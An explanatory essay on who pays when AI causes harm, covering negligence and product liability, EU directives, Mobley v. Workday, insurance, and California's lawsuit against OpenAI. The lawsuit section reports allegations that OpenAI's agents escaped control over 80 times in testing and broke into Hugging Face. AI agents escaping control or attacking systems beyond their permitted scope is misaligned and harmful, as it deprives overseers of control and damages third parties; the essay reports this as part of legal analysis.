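The families of the children killed in Minab are unlikely to get compensation from an American court, because the main law that lets people sue the US government excludes claims over combat and injuries suffered abroad. People harmed by civilian uses of AI have better prospects, but they still need a legal basis for their claim and evidence to support it.

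### Fault and defect

Most such claims rely on negligence or product liability. In a negligence claim, the claimant (the person who sues) must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm the law compensates. She must show that each of these is more likely than not. A cyclist hit by a driver who was reading a text message could usually do so.

Under strict product liability, a claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect harmed her, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If a kettle's defective handle breaks and the water scalds her, the manufacturer has to pay even if it ran its factory carefully.

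Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays only for injuries caused by a defect in its product. A program that detects strokes can miss one without being defective, just as a kitchen knife can cut someone without being defective. US law is also unsettled on how far product liability covers software. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's suicide against the company behind Character.AI, a companion chatbot, but only where they concerned the app's design and not the ideas in its conversations.

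### A missed stroke

Suppose a woman arrives at a hospital with a numb right arm. Software marks her brain scan as clear, a radiologist with a long queue agrees, and she goes home. Two days later she has lost the use of her hand. Another doctor looks at the first scan and sees a blocked artery.

She can sue the hospital for negligence. It clearly owed her a duty of care, so the first dispute would be over whether a competent radiologist would have seen the blockage. In England, a doctor usually isn't negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same and had logical reasons for it. As hospitals come to rely on such software, a doctor who follows it may find it easier to show that other doctors would have done the same. She could also argue that the hospital was careless to buy the software without testing it on its own patients, or to give the radiologist too little time.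 She would need the hospital's internal records to support either argument.

Her claim is most likely to fail on causation. If prompt treatment would have given her a 40% chance of keeping the use of her hand, an English court would award her nothing for losing it, because she would probably have lost it anyway. If the chance had been 60%, she could receive full damages. The House of Lords took this approach in 1987 with a boy whose hospital had missed a hip injury and deprived him of a 25% chance of recovery. Many American states would award partial damages for a lost chance like this.

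She can also sue the developer, but she has to show that the software was defective. If it finds 90% of strokes and no product could reasonably do better, it may have missed hers without being defective. Her case would be stronger if the software missed far more strokes in women than in men, or if an update had made it worse. In the United States, a 2008 Supreme Court decision protects manufacturers from most such claims if their device went through the FDA's full approval process. Most AI devices have reached the market through a lighter process that doesn't give this protection.

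### A message from the bank

The second claimant is a retired teacher in Leeds. She receives a message that seems to come from her bank and transfers £9,000 to a fraudster, who wrote the message with a language model that its developer hosts. Her legal claim against him is simple, but nobody can find him.

Before she can sue the developer, she has to find out which model the fraudster used. She would then have to persuade a court that the developer owed her a duty of care. English and American courts seldom require a company to protect strangers from purely financial loss or from someone else's crime, and her case involves both. The developer can also argue that it didn't breach any duty, because the fraudster's request looked like one from a bank's own staff.

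She would also have to show that she would probably have kept her money without the model. Suppose the fraudster sends 10,000 messages. 10 people would have fallen for his own clumsy writing, and 18 fall for the model's version. The model caused 8 of the 18 losses, so there is a 44% chance that any one victim would have kept her money without it. All 18 would fail to prove causation, and the developer would pay nothing for the 8 extra losses. If 25 people had fallen for the model's version, the chance would be 60% and all 25 could pass this test, including the 10 he would have fooled anyway.

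The teacher should claim from her bank instead. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims who are tricked into making a transfer within the UK, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. She doesn't have to prove that either bank was careless, though her bank can refuse if she was grossly careless. The rule also gives both banks a reason to stop suspicious payments, whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

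### Europe's new rules for defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. It covers products that companies first supply in the EU on or after 9 December 2026. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products*, gives the start date as 10 December because it follows the original wording, which the EU corrected in May 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 law, which doesn't mention software. However, a substantial update can make an old program count as a new product.

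The directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or over the internet, and treats an AI developer as its manufacturer. A company that sells someone else's model under its own brand is also a manufacturer. If the developer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative. When several companies are liable for the same harm, the claimant can claim the whole sum from any of them, and the companies then divide it among themselves.

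A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the preamble of the EU directive, warnings can't make a defective product safe. The developer of the stroke software couldn't avoid liability just by telling hospitals that the software misses some strokes. The radiologist's mistake wouldn't reduce what the developer owes the patient either, although the developer might later recover part of the money from the hospital.

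The preamble also addresses the responsibility gap for machines that learn. It states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. But under the directive, the manufacturer is not liable if it can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. Developers of large models will probably rely on this defence, since researchers still can't fully explain how such models work. The patient could reply that the defect was the lack of adequate testing or safeguards, which the developer knew about. Courts will have to decide how to apply the two rules together. Governments can also remove the defence for some products.

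Most of the directive's limits concern the kind of loss. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination, so neither a victim like the teacher nor the rejected job applicant in Lyon would get anything under it.

The directive bars companies from using contracts to exclude liability for the losses it covers, but not for other losses. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan makes customers bear losses caused by its AI agent, and a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people but not for lost money.

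### How disclosure helps the patient prove her case

The stroke patient can't see how the developer tested its software. Under the directive, once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The court can require the developer to compile new documents from its records and present them in an understandable form. It can also protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees them.

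In some situations, the court must presume part of her case unless the developer proves otherwise.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The developer fails to disclose the evidence it has to | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use | The product was defective |
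| The claimant has proved a defect, and it typically causes this kind of harm | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last presumption matters most for AI. The European Union's example is a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. She doesn't have to explain why those workings make her case difficult, but she does have to show that a defect was likely. A doctor's report that the blockage was obvious on the scan might help. Showing only that she had a stroke and the software missed it may not be enough.

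Liability and disclosure support each other. Records that a developer keeps for a regulator can later help a patient prove a defect, and they can also help a careful developer show that its product was safe. A developer without records will struggle to rebut a presumption against it, and if the law required its product to keep logs and there are none, the court presumes that the product is defective.

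The delay to the EU AI Act weakens this connection, because the Act's rules on logs for high-risk systems won't apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028. Until then, a patient can rely on missing logs only if another law required them. Each country must also put the directive into national law by 9 December. If a government is late, claimants generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

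### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

That law would have helped people whose claims depended on proving fault. If a claimant could make a plausible case that a high-risk system had harmed her, a court could have ordered its developer or deployer to disclose evidence about the system. If she then proved that the defendant had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could have presumed that the breach affected what the system did. She would still have had to prove that the system's output caused her loss.

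The applicant in Lyon lost more from the withdrawal than the stroke patient did, because the Product Liability Directive excludes discrimination and covers companies that supply a product, not an employer that only uses it. She can still sue under French discrimination law, but without the proposed rules that would have helped her get the employer's records. The proposal would have done less for scam victims, since it let each country decide whether to compensate purely financial loss and would not have made developers liable without fault.

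Incidents during testing have revived the debate. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that members of the European Parliament see gaps in the law that leave people and businesses without full protection when AI companies' experiments go wrong. For example, Hugging Face couldn't use the new directive to seek compensation for the break-in, even if OpenAI's agents were defective, because the directive compensates only individuals.

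In a parliamentary debate in October 2026, Socialist and Green members asked for a new liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted it to cover testing and development and compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. But the Act's fines go to public authorities, not to the people or companies harmed. Stanciuc also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

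### When someone else commits the crime

Unlike the stroke software, which failed at its task, the fraudster's model produced what he asked for, and he chose to use it to steal. A developer is usually liable in negligence for misuse only if the crime was foreseeable and a reasonable precaution would have prevented it.

Misuse of AI is easy to foresee in general, and developers' own reports about the criminals they catch show that they know some customers commit fraud. But courts usually look for more specific signs that the harm was foreseeable. A developer that left a fraudster's account open after three complaints about it would be in a much weaker position than one that missed an ordinary-looking request.

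The developer will also argue that the fraudster's decision broke the chain of causation. Courts often accept this when someone freely and deliberately commits a crime, but they make an exception if the risk of that crime was the reason to take care. A landlord who leaves every flat's keys in the lobby can't avoid liability by blaming the burglar. A developer that ignored warnings about an account is like the landlord, because the reason to investigate was to stop the fraud. British Columbia's lawsuit against OpenAI may show how courts treat a developer whose staff had noticed a particular user.

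A claim that the developer knowingly helped the criminal is harder to win. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that social media companies had aided an Islamic State attack by letting the group use their services. The companies had treated its members much like any other users. A language model contributes more than a social network because it writes the message, but its developer may know just as little about the user.

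To decide whether a precaution was reasonable, American judges sometimes compare its cost with the harm it would be expected to prevent. A company is careless if it omits a precaution when

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm.

Suppose a better fraud filter would cost a developer $5 million a year, including the business lost when it blocks honest customers. It would stop fraudsters from using the model to cheat 2,000 people of $4,000 each. That would prevent $8 million in losses, so omitting the filter looks careless. But suppose three-quarters of those losses would happen anyway, because the fraudsters would switch to an open-weight model. The filter then prevents only $2 million in losses, and the developer can argue that it isn't worth the cost. Courts should be wary of this argument, because every developer could claim that fraudsters would just switch to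 another developer's model.

Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer's liability for harm involving a criminal depends on whether its product was defective. If a burglar exploits a security flaw in an AI door lock and injures the resident, the lock's manufacturer may have to compensate her in full, even though the burglar chose to attack her. But if a chatbot tells him how to pick an ordinary lock, it has worked as designed, so the resident would have to argue that it is defective because the public is entitled to expect it to refuse.

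### Open-weight developers

A court couldn't blame an open-weight developer for failing to monitor users it can't see, so a claimant would have to challenge the decision to publish the model or the developer's earlier testing and safeguards. If the fraudster or someone else then removed the safeguards, the developer could point to a second deliberate act between its decision and the harm.

The Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a company builds an exempt AI model into a product it sells, the company, not the volunteers who wrote the model, is liable for the model's defects. The exemption doesn't cover software supplied in exchange for money, or for personal data that the supplier uses for more than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The exemption is less clear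 when a large company publishes a model for free to attract customers to its paid services. A court might well call that a commercial activity. If a model's licence restricts how people use it, the court might also have to decide whether the model is open-source.

### Should the developer pay?

The main argument for making developers liable is that they are often in the best position to prevent the harm. A developer can improve a safeguard once and protect everyone its customers might target, while each potential victim can only be careful with their own messages. Developers can also include the cost of compensation in their prices, so customers pay for the product's risks and safer developers can charge less. When the criminal can't be found, victims bear most of the cost unless the developer pays.

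One objection to liability is that it discourages openness. A developer that publishes its model loses control over how people use it, so broad liability would favour companies that keep their models closed. Liability can also discourage openness about risks, because a threat report shows that the developer knew about a type of crime, and an internal test that finds a danger can become a claimant's best evidence. A company might respond by looking for fewer dangers. The European presumptions reduce this incentive, because missing evidence can also count against the company. American negligence claims over misuse have no exact equivalent, although judges can penalise a company that destroys evidence.

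The other objection is that liability would be unfair, since the fraudster chose to steal and the developer's honest customers would pay higher prices because of him. This is a good reason not to make developers pay for every crime that involves their models. It is much less persuasive when the developer ignored a specific warning, or released a model that its own tests had shown would help with serious crimes. Limiting liability to such cases would still give developers a reason to be careful. But it would leave the teacher with no claim against the developer, which is a reason to keep rules like the one that makes her bank refund her.

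### California's case against OpenAI

State officials can sue, as can victims. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. He had subpoenaed the company at the start of October. Duball quotes him as saying that developers have "a moral and legal responsibility" to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks, during testing as well as after release.

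The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two older laws that aren't specific to AI. Legislators gave up liability provisions in SB 53 before California passed it, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

The first of the two is the state's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control, while it deliberately omitted or removed safeguards during tests and missed signs that its agents had escaped. The second is public nuisance law, which covers unreasonable interference with public rights. In the complaint, Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. He calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI has admitted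 losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He is also seeking the return of money that people and organisations lost, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026).

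The size of the penalty would depend on what counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control, each defendant would owe $200,000. If it counted one misleading statement to each of 10 million Californian users, the figure would be $25 billion. Courts have a lot of discretion and are unlikely to go that far.

OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. Bonta disputes the last point. He alleges in his complaint that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about.

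The nuisance claim is probably harder to win than the deception claim. A nuisance claim has succeeded in California before. In 2017 an appeal court upheld much of a ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous, and they later settled for $305 million. But lead paint stays on walls for decades, while the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. The state will have to show that the danger continues, which is one reason the 80 other incidents matter. The deception claim depends more on what OpenAI promised and what its staff knew. If the case goes ahead, the state can ask a judge to order disclosure of the records OpenAI allegedly withheld.

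At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida was the first, in June, and its complaint also named Altman as a defendant, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

### Does a software vendor answer for biased hiring?

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California is considering whether job applicants can sue the supplier of hiring software as well as the employer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and got none of them. He argues that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

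Workday replied that it isn't an employer and only supplies tools. In July 2024 the judge let the main claims proceed because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had handed part of their traditional role, rejecting or advancing candidates, to Workday's software. That could make Workday the employers' agent and directly liable under discrimination law. The developer of an ordinary spreadsheet wouldn't be an agent, because the employer would still select the candidates.

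In May 2025 the judge allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action, which applicants over 40 can join. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. The judge decided only that the claims were similar enough to proceed together, and left for later whether the software discriminates.

A collective action could compare many cases, which the applicant in Lyon can't do, and show whether the software rejects older people more often. If Mobley wins, vendors will have a strong reason to test their tools before selling them. Employers would remain liable too, even when a vendor's software made the decision.

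### Harm that nobody can prove or pay for

Liability works badly when victims can't connect their loss to a company. A victim may never learn that a model wrote the message that harmed them, and nobody can trace unmarked text from an open-weight model to its developer. Court-ordered disclosure doesn't help until the victim knows whom to sue. When the military or police use AI, official secrecy makes the connection even harder to establish. Liability also works badly when the total harm is large but each person's share is too small to sue over.

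Liability can give a company too little reason to prevent very large disasters, because the company may be unable to pay for the damage. Suppose a company worth $5 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $50 billion in damage. The expected harm is $500 million, but the company can lose at most $5 billion, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. A $100 million precaution that removes the risk would be well worth it for society, but not for the company's shareholders. Higher damages awards wouldn't change this, because the company already couldn't pay the full amount.

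Compulsory insurance could help. American nuclear plants must carry private insurance and pay into a shared fund after a large accident. If an AI developer had to insure against the full $50 billion, an insurer would want to know how well the developer controlled the risk and could charge less for better safeguards. But insurers price risks from past losses, and AI disasters have little history. One faulty model could also lead to claims from thousands of customers at once.

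Insurers have started to limit what ordinary policies cover when AI causes harm. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered clauses that insurers can add to general business liability policies to exclude harm from generative AI. A business whose policy doesn't mention AI may still be covered for an injury its software causes, and a hospital's malpractice insurance may cover a doctor who relied on a faulty program, but both should check for exclusions.

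Specialist policies cover some of the rest. The German insurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can cover legal claims when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. Such a policy might not pay for the missed stroke if the software had always missed 10% of strokes. Insurance probably wouldn't cover much of California's claim against OpenAI either, because state law generally doesn't let companies insure against returning money they gained unlawfully or against harm they caused wilfully.

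If a liable company is insolvent and has no insurance, its victims may get nothing. The Product Liability Directive allows but doesn't require EU governments to set up compensation schemes for these victims, preferably without public money.
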